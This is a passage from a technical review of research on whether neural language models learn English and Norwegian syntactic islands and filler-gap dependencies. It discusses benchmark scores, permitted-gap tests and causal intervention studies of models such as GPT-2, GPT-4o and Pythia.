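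The newest work sets a more demanding standard by testing whether models match the degrees of acceptability in people's judgments. Boguraev and Mahowald tested models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters, using 400 minimal pairs for each pair of joined verb phrases. The models' licensing scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.54 to 0.80, which means they account for 29% to 64% of the variation in those ratings. All the models did well on sentences without a gap. On sentences with a gap, they did better when people found the extraction more acceptable.

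These results don't show that the larger network's behaviour in 2019 was correct. Boguraev and Mahowald studied gaps inside a verb phrase, some of which people accept. The sentence about the antique shop has nothing after "and", and no known exception covers it.

### Phrases as subjects

To test subjects, Wilcox and colleagues (2018) used a phrase that permits a gap when it is an object:

- I know who the family bought the painting by __ last year.
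- \*I know who the painting by __ fetched a high price at auction.

If a network has learned the restriction, the link should weaken in the second sentence but not the first. The larger network showed no significant weakening in either. The smaller one showed it in both, as if every phrase beginning with "by" were an island. A test using only the second sentence would therefore have wrongly suggested that the smaller network had learned the restriction.

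For subject islands, the 2019 paper compared a gap inside the subject only with a gap in place of the whole subject, as in "I know what __ fetched a high price", and the smaller network passed. Its example of a subject island also contains a relative clause, which makes it a complex noun phrase too. Under the stricter comparisons from 2018, the smaller network would fail on both subject islands and embedded questions, and its total would fall from six to four.

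Neither BLiMP nor PoSH-Bench has pairs of this kind, so newer models' scores on these benchmarks can't show whether this has changed. The right answer is also less certain than for most islands. Abeillé and colleagues' results suggest that people accept some gaps in subjects when the preposition moves to the front, so a new test would have to score those sentences separately.

### Subject clauses

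Neither network showed a significantly weaker link between "who" and the gap in "I know who for the seniors to defeat __ will be trivial". GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o did no better on BLiMP's version of this island, each scoring 48.0%. We can't tell from these scores whether the models were guessing or choosing by position.

Scheinberg and colleagues looked closely at how Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, dealt with one of these pairs:

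- Who had the patients' cleaning those banks upset __?
- \*Who had the patients' cleaning __ upset those banks?

In the first question, the cleaning of the banks upset somebody. In the second, the patients cleaned somebody, and this upset the banks. When prompted to reason step by step, Sonnet called both sentences confusing and picked the second because it looked more like a normal English sentence.

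Sonnet then received an explanation of the rule. In one attempt, it identified the subject of the first question as "the patients' cleaning", leaving out "those banks", and chose wrongly. In another, it identified the whole clause and chose correctly, which Scheinberg and colleagues counted as a success. But its reasoning included the mistaken claim that "those banks" had moved out of the subject in the second question. "Those banks" is the object of "upset", and the phrase that moved is "who".

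Explanations helped less with islands than with most other areas of grammar. On the five island paradigms that Scheinberg and colleagues selected as difficult, GPT-4o scored 77.2% with a plain question, 79.1% with an explanation by Sonnet and 82.1% with one by OpenAI's o1. The gain over an irrelevant explanation was larger, at ten points, partly because the irrelevant text lowered the score. With both an explanation and step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o went from 73.3% to 98.7% on words like "ever", which need a negative or similar word nearby, but it scored only 80.5% on islands.

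Scheinberg and colleagues suggest that islands are harder because a model must first identify which words belong together. Sonnet's first attempt fits this explanation, since a model that has misidentified the subject can't correctly apply the rule about subject clauses.

People probably hesitate over these pairs too. *BLiMP* kept a paradigm if most judges agreed with the official label on at least four of the five pairs they saw. Agreement from 11 of the 20 judges was enough for any one pair, so the rule doesn't guarantee that individuals were confident. The good sentence about the patients is hard to understand on a first reading, and many people might choose between the two sentences almost at random. GPT-4o's 48% means it failed to make the distinction that linguists make, but people's accuracy on these pairs may also be well below 100%.

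### The scores side by side

The table gives the method next to each result. "Licensing" means the change in the licensing interaction, "choice" means a prompted choice between two sentences, and "probability" means a comparison of sentence probabilities.

| Island | Two recurrent networks, 2018 and 2019 | GPT-4o, 2025 | GPT-2 and GPT-5.4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjunct | Weaker in both (licensing) | 86.7% (choice) | GPT-2: 97.4% (probability); GPT-5.4: 96.4% (choice) |
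| Embedded question | Weaker than after "that" only in the larger (licensing) | 86.7% (choice) | GPT-2: 93.2% (probability); GPT-5.4: 93.6% (choice) |
| Complex noun phrase | Weaker in 7 of 8 comparisons (licensing) | 68.0% (choice) | GPT-2: 94.8% (probability); GPT-5.4: 96.4% (choice) |
| Left branch | Weaker in both (licensing) | Simple question: 99.3%; echo question: 92.0% (choice) | Not tested |
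| Coordination | Weaker in both, but still present in the larger (licensing) | Object: 92.0%; left branch: 93.3% (choice) | Not tested |
| Phrase as subject | Neither treated subjects and objects differently (licensing) | Not tested | Not tested |
| Subject clause | Weaker in neither (licensing) | 48.0% (choice) | Not tested |

A row can't be read from left to right as a history of progress, because the columns differ in method, sentences and number of items. A significant fall in the licensing interaction also can't be converted to a percentage. Even in the last column, GPT-2 and GPT-5.4 were tested on the same pairs but gave different kinds of answer.

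GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o make a fairer comparison because they answered the same questions about the same pairs. GPT-4o scored 20 points higher than GPT-3.5 on embedded questions, 14 points higher on left branches in echo questions and 9 points higher on left branches inside coordination. On complex noun phrases it gained fewer than 5 points, which is too little to be meaningful with 50 pairs. It did no better on adjuncts or subject clauses.

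On this evidence, subject clauses are the hardest type, followed by complex noun phrases. This ranking comes from models that OpenAI has since replaced several times. GPT-5.4, a newer model, can handle at least one set of complex noun phrases, but its results don't cover subject clauses, so it's unclear whether the most persistent failure remains.

### What an average can hide

GPT-4o averaged 83% over the eight BLiMP paradigms. Individual people, also choosing between two sentences, averaged 84.9%. GPT-4o was at chance on subject clauses and got nearly a third of the complex noun phrases wrong, so the similar averages don't show that it judged islands about as well as people did.

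BLiMP's design also raises the average because it has two paradigms each for left branches and coordination, GPT-4o's best types, and one for each of the others. Weighting the six types equally lowers the average to just under 80%.

Smaller models can do even worse on one island type despite a respectable average. On PoSH-Bench, transformers trained on 10 million words averaged 68.2% over three islands, with 93.7% on embedded questions but only 37.4% on complex noun phrases, where they usually preferred the bad sentence. Manna and colleagues' small model similarly did well on adjuncts but had the wrong preference on complex noun phrases throughout training.

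## Permitted gaps inside islands as a check on the model

A model could do well on most island tests by following a crude rule, such as never linking a filler to a gap inside a subject, an adjunct or one half of a coordination. It would pass even the strictest licensing test, because the link would be strong in ordinary positions and absent inside every island. Testing permitted gaps would reveal the problem, because the rule wrongly excludes sentences like "Which explanation did you reject __ without considering __?"

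### Building the pairs

Each of these good sentences has two gaps:

- Across-the-board: I know what the critic praised __ on Monday and condemned __ on Friday.
- Parasitic gap in an adjunct: I know which explanation you rejected __ without discussing __ first.
- Parasitic gap in a subject: I know who the rumour about __ will upset __ tomorrow.

The useful comparisons come from filling one gap at a time, and the three constructions react differently:

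| Construction | Both gaps | First gap only | Second gap only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across-the-board | Good | Bad | Bad |
| Parasitic gap in an adjunct | Good | Good | Bad |
| Parasitic gap in a subject | Good | Bad | Good |

Across-the-board extraction needs a gap in both halves of the coordination, so "what the critic praised __ on Monday and condemned the bread on Friday" is bad. A parasitic gap is optional, so "which explanation you rejected __ without discussing the evidence first" is good. But "which explanation you rejected the theory without discussing __ first" is bad, because the gap in the adjunct needs another gap outside it.

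In the adjunct row, comparing "both gaps" with "second gap only" shows whether that outside gap affects the model's handling of the adjunct gap. A model with the crude rule shows a weak link to the adjunct gap in both sentences, while a model that hasn't learned that adjuncts are islands shows a strong link in both. The single gaps that speakers accept can reveal another mistake, since a model that had learned only that gaps come in pairs would wrongly reject them.

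*Exploring Gaps in the APS* (2025) describes a suitable design for testing parasitic gaps. It has 40 items, each written in eight versions, with or without the filler, the first gap and the second gap. For each of the four combinations of gaps, the tester compares the surprisal of the same words with and without the filler. This avoids comparing a common word like "you" with a rarer one like "soon".

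### Seven models and two exceptions

*Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability* (Wilcox, Futrell and Levy, 2021) reported that language models learn both the link between fillers and gaps and the islands that weaken it. If a learner with no built-in knowledge of grammar can learn both from text, islands are no longer good evidence that children are born with such knowledge. *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) responded with a test of permitted gaps.

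They used seven models. The last column converts the training text into years of a child's experience, at about 11 million words a year:

| Model | Training text | Equivalent experience |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network and transformer trained on speech to children | 8.6 million words | 10 months |
| Recurrent network and transformer trained on Wikipedia | 90 million | 8 years |
| GPT-2 | 8 billion | 730 years |
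| GPT-3 | 114 billion | 10,300 years |
| GPT-J, an open model from 2021 | 402 billion | 36,540 years |

All seven models correctly assigned a low probability to the gap in an ordinary island violation, "I know who the question whether __ jumped surprised Mary yesterday". But on a first example of each permitted construction, all seven assigned a higher probability to the ungrammatical continuation than to the grammatical one.

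One example might have been unlucky, so Lan and colleagues also used their 8,064 generated sets for parasitic gaps and another 6,624 for across-the-board extraction. An across-the-board set includes these two sentences:

- I know who John met __ recently and is going to annoy __ soon.
- \*I know who John met __ recently and is going to annoy you soon.

The sentences are identical up to "annoy", so the model's preference for a gap is:

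$$\Delta = S(\text{you}) - S(\text{soon})$$

The direct score is the share of sets in which Δ is positive after a filler. The comparative score is the share in which Δ is larger with a filler than without one ("I know that John met Bob recently and is going to annoy ..."). Rearranging the terms shows that the comparative score is also the share of sets with a positive licensing interaction.

GPT-3 did best on the direct score, with 40.9% for parasitic gaps and 71.6% for across-the-board extraction. No other model exceeded 18.1% for parasitic gaps or 30.1% for across-the-board extraction. The comparative scores were mostly higher, but Lan and colleagues considered only those of GPT-3 and GPT-J convincing.

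The Wikipedia transformer's comparative score for parasitic gaps was 14.4%. If the filler had no consistent effect, the score would be about 50%, so the filler and the first gap together usually made a second gap less expected. Perhaps the model had learned that each filler goes with one gap, as it does in nearly all sentences.

### Too little evidence or too weak a learner

Lan and colleagues treat the models as stand-ins for a better learner that has no bias towards human grammar. They don't claim that the models resemble children. They argue that if the models don't learn even a rough approximation of the pattern from a realistic amount of text, the text probably contains too little evidence for it, and children must contribute something of their own.

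They therefore give little weight to GPT-3's scores, since no child hears 10,000 years of speech. That is reasonable in an argument about children, but the amount of training is irrelevant to whether GPT-3 has internalised the exceptions. On that question, 71.6% is a partial success.

A failure could also mean the model is a poor learner. To check this, Lan and colleagues retrained the Wikipedia transformer after adding 200 sentences generated from templates, such as "I know who John saw yesterday and kissed today". These were simpler than the test sentences, so the model couldn't succeed just by memorising them.

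| Score | Original text | With added sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Across-the-board, direct | 13.7% | 35.8% |
| Across-the-board, comparative | 56.7% | 97.2% |
| Parasitic gaps, direct | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Parasitic gaps, comparative | 14.4% | 65.5% |

The model could evidently do better with more suitable text, which suggests that Wikipedia contains too little of it. Lan and colleagues call this conclusion tentative. They retrained the model only once, and Wikipedia may contain indirect evidence that a better learner could use.

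The comparative scores may also overstate the improvement. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that a model could score well by associating "who" with "soon", and "that" with "you", anywhere in a sentence. The added sentences encourage this shortcut because they include only the good combinations, those with both a filler and a gap or with neither. The eight-version design would reveal the shortcut, which would also favour a gap after "condemned" in "what the critic praised the bread on Monday and condemned __ on Friday".

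### Problems with the pairs

Pistotti and colleagues, who pointed out the ambiguity of "John's talking", also objected to subjects like "Bob's decision to dance with __". These are more complicated than the parasitic gaps in adjuncts that linguists usually cite, which may have hurt GPT-2's performance. On their ten simpler sets, GPT-2's mean licensing interaction was significantly above zero (95% interval 0.39 to 5.01 bits), but its mean preference for a gap after a filler wasn't (*p* = 0.066).

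Their criticism doesn't cover the across-the-board pairs, which are ambiguous in a different way. In "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy you soon", a reader can take "who" as both the object of "met" and the subject of "is going to annoy", so that the sentence is about someone John met who will soon annoy you. Linguists usually reject this mixture of object and subject gaps, but the error is subtle, and a model that accepts it can reasonably predict "you". Giving the second half its own subject, as in "and Mary is going to annoy __ soon", removes the problem.

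### GPT-4's judgments

Johnsen got much more favourable results in 2025 by asking GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 405B, a large open model from Meta, to rate sentences from 1 to 5. The test had 80 sets in English and Norwegian, covering parasitic gaps, across-the-board extraction and yes-no questions. GPT-4's ratings were almost perfect for English parasitic gaps and strong for Norwegian ones. For across-the-board extraction, they matched the expected rating in 83% of English items but only 29% of Norwegian ones. LLaMA-3 showed a similar contrast, with ratings off by an average of 0.5 points in English and 1.86 in Norwegian.

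The clearest evidence comes from sentences where a pronoun fills the gap that the parasitic gap depends on, such as "Which organization did you donate money to it because you believed in __?" GPT-4 reliably gave these low ratings. The other comparisons are less secure because Johnsen also labels a sentence ungrammatical when a pronoun fills the optional gap, as in "the kind of dog which everyone who owns it often takes __ to the vet". A model that rated this sentence 5 would be right, but would be marked down if the scoring followed the label.

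GPT-4 is newer and more capable than any of the seven models in the earlier test, so some of the difference probably reflects real progress. Lan and colleagues' results also support this, since the models trained on the most text had the highest comparative scores. However, the retraining experiment shows that 200 relevant sentences can greatly improve a model's performance without making it larger.

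GPT-2's scores on parasitic gaps range from 5.6% to 80%, depending on the sentences and the scoring rule. In one study, GPT-3 did much better on across-the-board extraction than on parasitic gaps, whereas in another, GPT-4 did better on parasitic gaps. If GPT-4 were simply a stronger version of the same kind of learner, we'd expect it to improve on both without reversing their order. The studies also used different sentences, with Johnsen's parasitic gaps in adjuncts and relative clauses, and Lan and colleagues' in phrases like "John's talking to __".

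These studies can't show how much each factor contributed, because several changed at once. A fairer comparison would test one recent model with accessible probabilities on both sets of sentences, collecting both surprisals and ratings. Repeating this with smaller models from the same family would show the effect of size.

### A language with fewer islands

Norwegian provides another kind of permitted gap. It allows extraction from many embedded questions, so the word-for-word equivalent of this sentence is normal:

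- That was the book that I wondered whether he had read __.

If a network trained on English only weakly links a filler to a gap after "whether", it may have learned a restriction, or its design may prevent it from linking fillers to gaps in embedded questions, whatever text it is trained on. English results can't distinguish these explanations. If a network of the same design makes the link after training on Norwegian, the design can't be the obstacle. If that network still rejects gaps inside subjects, it hasn't just learned to accept gaps everywhere.

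Whether embedded questions are islands in Norwegian seems to vary by speaker and by type of dependency. Kush, Lohndal and Sprouse (2018), in *Investigating variation in island effects*, found that Norwegians' judgments of questions resembled those of English and Italian speakers for most islands. For "whether" clauses, however, individuals differed widely, and many showed no island effect. In *Comparing island effects for different dependency types in Norwegian* (2022), Kobzeva and colleagues found a small but significant effect when a question word was moved out of an embedded question, but none when the gap was formed by relativization. This difference may be consistent with Abeillé and colleagues' rule about focus. A model trained on Norwegian should therefore allow these gaps, perhaps a little less readily in questions.

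### What networks learn from Norwegian

In *Neural Networks Can Learn Patterns of Island-insensitivity in Norwegian* (2023), Kobzeva, Arehalli and colleagues trained three recurrent networks on 113 million words of Norwegian Wikipedia. They measured the two halves of the licensing interaction separately, in both questions and relative clauses.

Norwegian speakers reject gaps inside subjects and inside clauses of time, as English speakers do. In the networks, the link between filler and gap weakened significantly in both. For the clauses of time, one control sentence had the same distance between filler and gap as the island sentence, and another had the same number of clauses. The link was weaker in the island than in either control, so neither distance nor the number of clauses can explain the result. A small effect remained, usually under 1 bit.

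The researchers then compared "whether" clauses across languages. They adapted and extended Wilcox and colleagues' English items to make 48, translated them, and gave each version to a network trained on that language. The networks had the same design and were trained on similar amounts of text. In Norwegian, the link was as strong after *om* ("whether") as after *at* ("that"), but in English it was weaker after "whether" than after "that". This difference was significant for both halves of the interaction.

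Kobzeva, Arehalli and colleagues (2025), in *Learning filler-gap dependencies with neural language models*, repeated the comparison with new items and added transformers with GPT-2's architecture, trained from scratch on the same Wikipedia text. In both architectures, the link was again weaker after "whether" in English but not in Norwegian, so the contrast doesn't depend on one kind of network.

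Other results were less human-like. The English models treated "He found out what they confirmed when __ is scheduled" as worse than the version without "when", but the filler still made the words after the gap about 1 bit less surprising, roughly the same effect as for some permitted gaps. The models succeeded only about half the time if success means that the effects inside islands fall to zero.

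The models were also too strict in ordinary sentences. When each clause between the filler and the gap began with "that", the link between them had mostly disappeared by the third clause, though it lasted longer without "that". In an earlier study, "that" made no difference to people's judgments of sentences with two levels of embedding.

### Where the Norwegian pattern comes from

The Norwegian networks could have learned from examples that embedded questions permit such gaps. In a hand-checked sample of more than 5,600 embedded questions from the networks' training text, Kobzeva and colleagues found 33 containing a gap whose filler was outside the question. Thirty of these fillers headed relative clauses and three were topics. None was a question word, yet the networks also allowed gaps with question words as fillers. The networks seem to have generalized from one construction to another,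 although they may instead have combined several shallow cues.

Norwegian children face a similar task. *Learning island-insensitivity from the input* (Kush, Sant and Strætkvern, 2021) reports that books for young readers contain extraction from relative clauses and embedded questions, but far less often than from ordinary clauses. Some forms that adults accept didn't occur in these books at all.

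Kobzeva and colleagues became more cautious between the two studies. In 2023 they wrote that the results led them to reassess how much innate, language-specific bias is needed to learn islands. In 2025 they concluded that the evidence doesn't show that such biases are unnecessary. Both sides of that debate expect children to learn from examples where languages differ, so the models' success with Norwegian "whether" clauses doesn't favour either. The 2025 conclusion relied more on the models' failures to generalise as people do. Kobzeva and colleagues also cite Suijkerbuijk and colleagues' (2023) work on Dutch as a sign that models' success may vary between languages.

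The Norwegian result may also reflect a shortcut. *Om* can also be a preposition meaning "about" or "around", so it appears in many more contexts than "whether". A network might allow a gap after *om* because of those other uses, without learning anything about embedded questions. Kobzeva and colleagues suggest varying how many prepositional uses the training text contains. If a network trained without the prepositional uses still linked fillers to gaps after *om*, it would have to be relying on something else, most likely the embedded questions themselves.

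## Whether one learned restriction lies behind the scores

Ross found that questions, relative clauses and topicalisation all obey the same islands. These four sentences have their gap in the same relative clause:

- \*I know what Ben carried the box that held __ yesterday.
- \*It was those cups that Ben carried the box that held __ yesterday.
- \*Those cups, Ben carried the box that held __ yesterday.
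- \*Those cups are tough to carry the box that held __ upstairs.

A model could reject all four because it has learned one restriction on relative clauses, or because it has learned four separate facts about questions, clefts, topicalisation and adjectives like "tough". Most of the scores so far come from questions, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

"One restriction" could also mean a single constraint that explains several types of island, as in Chomsky's subjacency. Ross made the weaker claim that each type has its own constraint, which applies to every construction of the relevant kind. A model could therefore match Ross's description without treating relative clauses and coordination alike.

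### Extra training on one construction

If a model uses one mechanism for all four constructions, training it on one should improve its performance on the others. Howitt and colleagues tested this in 2024 with the smaller of the two recurrent networks from Wilcox and colleagues' experiments. They added 864 grammatical sentences, none containing an island, to its Wikipedia training text and retrained it from scratch. Half were clefts such as "It is these cups that Ben bought today", and half were lookalikes without a filler or a gap, such as "It is clear that Ben bought bread today".

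| Construction | Original network | After the extra clefts |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded question | Linked filler and gap, less so inside the island | At a gap inside the island, the filler's effect was no longer clearly different from zero |
| Cleft | Linked filler and gap, but the island weakened only the effect at a gap | Improved, though a filler still made an object inside the island less surprising |
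| "Tough" sentence | Linked filler and gap, less so inside the island | At a gap, the filler's effect was as strong inside the island as outside |
| Topicalisation | Didn't learn the dependency | Still didn't learn it |

Only embedded questions met the strict criterion of no remaining effect, and only in sentences with a gap. This result came from far fewer sentences than the others, which makes its confidence interval more likely to include zero.

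Howitt and colleagues then added 864 sentences with and without topicalisation to the training data instead. The network learned that a filler makes a gap more likely, but not that it makes an object less likely. It assigned "the cheese" a higher probability in "The snacks, Mary bought the cheese" than in "In fact, Mary bought the cheese", although only the second sentence is grammatical. Howitt and colleagues concluded that the network learns each construction separately, from surface properties of its training text.

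The lack of transfer to topicalisation is weak support for this conclusion, because topicalisation may just be hard to teach this network. Even direct training on it only half succeeded. Questions and "tough" sentences had little room to improve outside islands because the network already linked their fillers and gaps. The damage to "tough" sentences is better evidence. If one restriction governed all the constructions, training on extra clefts shouldn't have both strengthened it in clefts and removed it from "tough" sentences.

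### Changing a prediction from inside the model

Retraining shows how a model's predictions change, but it doesn't show what produces them. Causal intervention changes the model's internal state while it processes a sentence. A simple version has four steps:

1. Run the model on "I know who the man liked", where a full stop should come next. Save its internal state at one word and one layer. This sentence is the source.
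2. Run the model on "I know that the man liked", where a word like "him" should come next. This sentence is the base.
3. At the same word and layer, replace part of the base state with the matching part of the source state.
4. Let the model finish its computation, and compare its prediction with the original one.

If the full stop becomes more probable, the copied part can affect whether the model expects a gap.

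The internal state is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the useful information is usually spread over many of them. A method called distributed alignment search therefore learns a direction, which is a weighted combination of all the numbers. It adjusts the weights until copying along that direction makes the model predict the source's next word. The model's own parameters don't change. If *b* is the base state, *s* the source state and *a* a direction of length 1, the new state is:

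$$b' = b + \big((s-b)\cdot a\big)\,a$$

Suppose a state had only two numbers, with *b* = (1, 2), *s* = (6, 2) and *a* = (0.6, 0.8). The difference *s* − *b* is (5, 0), and its size along *a* is 5 × 0.6 = 3. The new state is (1, 2) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.8, 4.4). It matches the source along *a* and still matches the base in the perpendicular direction.

Researchers measure the effect as a change in log odds. If "him" is 20 times as probable as the full stop before the copy, and the full stop is 5 times as probable as "him" afterwards, the odds have changed by a factor of 100 and the score is ln 100 ≈ 4.6.

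Researchers can then test the direction on another construction. If a direction learned from questions also makes a model expect a gap in clefts, the model probably uses some of the same processing for both.

### A shared dependency without a shared restriction

*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) studies seven constructions, including questions, relative clauses, clefts and topicalisation. It uses three Pythia models, which were built for research and have 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. In one experiment, the researchers learned a direction from six constructions and tested it on the seventh.

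They also tested the directions on two control tasks that don't involve fillers. One was agreement, as in "the boy is" and "the boys are". The other contrasted verbs like "ran" and "liked", which are followed by a full stop or "him", the same next words as in the filler-gap sentences. The second control is important because a direction that merely made full stops more likely would appear to transfer between constructions. In sentences with one clause, transfer to the left-out construction was significantly stronger than transfer to either control at every word tested.

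The sharing was uneven. Directions from common constructions tended to work in rarer ones that resembled them. Topicalisation benefited little despite being rare, perhaps because its filler is an ordinary phrase and not a word like "who". Transfer was also stronger when both fillers referred to people or both to things, even within one construction. Standard accounts of English filler-gap dependencies don't distinguish between people and things, so the models' mechanism seems to depend partly on particular words.

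*Filling in the Mechanisms* reports a similar mixture in a much smaller model, trained on 100 million words. Directions scored about 10 when tested on the construction they came from, 7.8 when taken from topicalisation and tested on questions, and 6.2 when taken from questions and tested on topicalisation. Howitt and colleagues' network did not learn topicalisation from a similar amount of text, but it had a different design, and they measured its predictions instead of its internal states.

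Neither intervention study tested islands. A model could use one mechanism to link fillers to gaps and still learn separately, for each construction, where the link fails. Bhattacharya and van Schijndel (2020), in *Filler-gaps that neural networks fail to generalize*, had already found signs of this combination in five recurrent networks. They trained each network a little more on 15 sentences of one type, then measured how much better it predicted other types. Training on acceptable filler-gap sentences improved prediction of unacceptable ones, and vice versa, more than training on scrambled versions did. This suggests that the networks had a general representation of the presence of a filler. But training on one island type didn't improve prediction of others that linguists attribute to the same principle, such as subjacency, in any way that pointed to a shared restriction.

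That negative result is about the wider sense of "one restriction". The networks might have grouped islands differently from the theories tested, or followed Ross's separate constraints.

Clause boundaries are another reason not to extend the 2025 results to islands. When Boguraev and colleagues took directions from one-clause sentences and applied them to two-clause sentences, the effect fell sharply at the first verb and recovered only towards the second. Many islands contain an extra clause, so a weak effect inside an island could come from the clause boundary alone.

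### Why some gaps after "and" are acceptable

Coordinated verb phrases avoid that problem because they don't need an extra clause. Their acceptability also varies widely, so researchers have more to explain than a simple contrast between good and bad sentences.

The human ratings come from *Islands Result from Clash of Functions*, a 2025 study by Fergus, Belluck and colleagues. They wrote 46 sentences with two verb phrases joined by "and", and turned each into a question about the object of the second verb. About 20 people rated each item on a scale from 1 to 7.

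Other tasks measured factors that might explain the ratings. In one, people said whether each sentence described a single complex event or two separate ones. Another measured the same thing indirectly through negation. "He didn't go out and buy milk" sounds natural because going out and buying milk make up one errand, whereas two unrelated activities usually need "or". The two measures correlated strongly (0.77). People also said which verb phrase expressed the main idea, and the researchers recorded whether the first verb had an object.

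Questions were more acceptable when the sentence described one event, when the second verb phrase expressed the main idea, and when the first verb had no object. These properties tend to occur together. For example, "went home and got" has all three, while "baked cookies and won" has none. The analysis couldn't separate their effects because the statistical models failed to converge when they included more than one property.

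A final experiment kept the questions the same and changed the context. A preceding sentence such as "She didn't go out and buy the lamp" raised the average rating by 0.50 points compared with no context. Putting the object in capitals raised it by another 0.44. Whether the first verb has an object can't explain either increase, since that didn't change. Fergus and colleagues attribute the first increase to readers seeing the actions as one event. But the baseline had no context, and a relevant context might help with any difficult question. The effect of the capitals is better controlled, and it fits Goldberg's discourse account.

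### The ordinary mechanism, blocked by degrees

Boguraev and Mahowald used 33 of the 46 verb pairs, leaving out those with a filler other than "what" or with words after the gap. They changed questions like "What did she bake cookies and win?" into "I know what she baked cookies and won", so that they could replace "what" with "that". These are some of the average licensing interactions for the three models they later examined internally:

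| Verb phrases | People (1 to 7) | GPT-2 | Pythia, 410 million parameters | Qwen2, 0.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| looked down and saw | 6.29 | 6.75 | 5.68 | 4.90 |
| ran out and got | 5.89 | 2.99 | 5.48 | 4.69 |
| drove to the market and bought | 5.24 | 4.29 | 3.13 | 4.66 |
| cooked dinner and read | 2.76 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 1.17 |
| read a magazine and enrolled in | 2.11 | 1.97 | 1.55 | 1.31 |
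| picked strawberries and wrote | 1.89 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.59 |

The table shows clear cases, which the researchers selected partly because people and models agreed on them. Even the correlations of 0.54 to 0.80 with people across all 33 verb pairs don't by themselves show that models follow fine differences, because a model could correlate well with people just by separating first verbs with an object from those without one. Calculating the correlation within each group would show whether the model does more than that.

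Directions learned from ordinary embedded questions also worked in joined verb phrases, and their effect was stronger the more readily the model allowed the gap. Boguraev and Mahowald took this as evidence that unacceptable pairs of verb phrases block the ordinary mechanism to varying degrees. As a control, they also learned directions from the same ordinary sentences with the expected next words swapped, and subtracted the effect of these directions.

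Part of this pattern follows from how the two quantities are defined. Write *z* for the log odds of a gap over an object. Copying the entire final state from the "what" sentence to the "that" sentence changes the log odds by:

$$z(\text{what}) - z(\text{that}) = \big(S[\text{what, object}] - S[\text{that, object}]\big) - \big(S[\text{what, gap}] - S[\text{that, gap}]\big)$$

The right-hand side is the licensing interaction, so any direction that carries a fairly constant share of the model's response to "what" will have a larger effect where that interaction is larger. The correlation between the direction's effect and the interaction therefore adds little evidence of blocking. The fact that a direction learned from sentences without coordination works in coordinated sentences at all is more informative.

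### What the models may be detecting

Boguraev and Mahowald also looked for the difference between acceptable and unacceptable pairs. They chose eight verb pairs of each kind, learned a direction from six of each, and tested it on the rest. Copying along this direction from a good sentence like "I saw what she looked down and saw" into a bad one like "I saw what she baked cookies and won" made the models expect a gap in the bad sentence. The positions of all 33 verb pairs along the direction also correlated strongly with the licensing interaction, including for pairs of middling acceptability. Boguraev and Mahowald compare the mechanism to a drawbridge that lets the filler reach the gap or cuts it off.

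The effect began at the first verb, although the researchers had expected it mainly at the second, where the gap becomes possible. In GPT-2 it was strong from the words after the first verb onwards, but in the other two models it was weak until the end.

The choice of verb pairs suggests a simple reason. None of the eight good pairs has an object in its first verb phrase ("looked down", "went home", "sat back"), and all eight bad pairs do ("baked cookies", "played soccer", "read a magazine"). A direction that recorded only whether an object had already appeared would separate the two groups perfectly. In the researchers' own check, a simple classifier sorted all 16 pairs correctly using only standard numerical representations of the words in the first verb phrase.

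The hypothesis about "and" comes from one site in GPT-2, the word "and" in a middle layer. Boguraev and Mahowald ran 100,000 short pieces of text from old books through the model and looked at which pieces fell near each end of the direction. Those near the good end included "crept up and stolen" and "look up and see", along with uses of "to" and "for". Those near the bad end included "meat and bread" and "books and papers", along with "or" and "nor". They suggest that the model represents two kinds of "and", one that relates an action to what follows from it and one that adds items to a list.

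This resembles Ross's idea that "went to the store and bought" isn't true coordination, but here the difference is one of degree. The direction may instead just reflect which kind of word the model predicts next. The next phrase almost has to contain a verb after "she looked down and", whereas a noun could follow "she baked cookies and", as in "cookies and cakes". Boguraev and Mahowald describe this analysis as qualitative and noisy, and acknowledge that they can't rule out surface properties such as whether the first verb takes an object.

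New verb pairs could separate the explanations:

| First verb phrase | One event | Two unrelated activities |
|---|---|---|
| No object | I know what she sat down and wrote __. | I know what she swims and teaches __. |
| Object | I know what she took a knife and cut __. | I know what she likes opera and teaches __. |

People would have to rate these sentences first. If a model distinguishes kinds of coordination, its link between filler and gap should be stronger in the left column of both rows. If it mainly detects objects, the link should differ between the rows.

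### How much an intervention can show

A successful intervention shows that changing a direction is enough to change a prediction, but not that the model normally makes the prediction that way. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that copying activations along a direction can trigger a dormant pathway that normally has no influence on the output.

In November 2026, Tanyel and Ayvaz reported a more general problem in *Whose Effect Is It?*. They found that copying a learned direction often changes the output more than copying the whole state that contains it. Suppose copying the whole state changes the log odds by 2 and copying only the learned direction changes them by 5. The effects of perpendicular parts approximately add, so the rest of the state must contribute about −3. Copying only the direction therefore leaves out an opposing influence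 that is present in the model's normal processing.

The training method encourages this because it keeps rewarding larger effects. On a benchmark of grammatical tasks, learned directions typically scored two to three times as high as copying the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz also examined 4,630 sites in six models where copying the whole state had no clear positive effect. Learned directions had a clear positive effect at 4,300 of these sites, though it was usually small.

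Both studies led by Boguraev used this training method, so the size of their effects doesn't measure how much the models rely on a direction. Their comparisons are more reliable, because an inflated effect doesn't explain why directions transfer better to other filler-gap constructions than to agreement. The result at "and" is more open to doubt, because it depends on GPT-2 actually using that site.

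Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a check that takes only a few extra runs per sentence pair. The researcher copies the whole state at the site, first alone and then together with another part of the sentence, and compares the larger of the two effects with the learned direction's effect. If copying the whole state has no effect, the learned direction isn't evidence that the model uses the site. The researcher also repeats the test with the model's attention fixed, to see whether the direction works by changing which words the model draws on. Applied to "and", the check would show whether GPT-2 normally passes relevant information through that word, but not whether the information concerns coordination, objects or the next word.

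### Grammar, words and other islands

Graded blocking is compatible with both a grammatical and a lexical account. A model could have a strict rule that gives a gap a probability of 0.5 when "and" isn't true coordination and 0.01 when it is. If the model treats the two readings as equally likely, the gap gets a probability of 0.255. Other degrees of uncertainty produce the other values between 0.01 and 0.5. A model without such a rule could produce the same values by adding up associations with particular verbs and objects.

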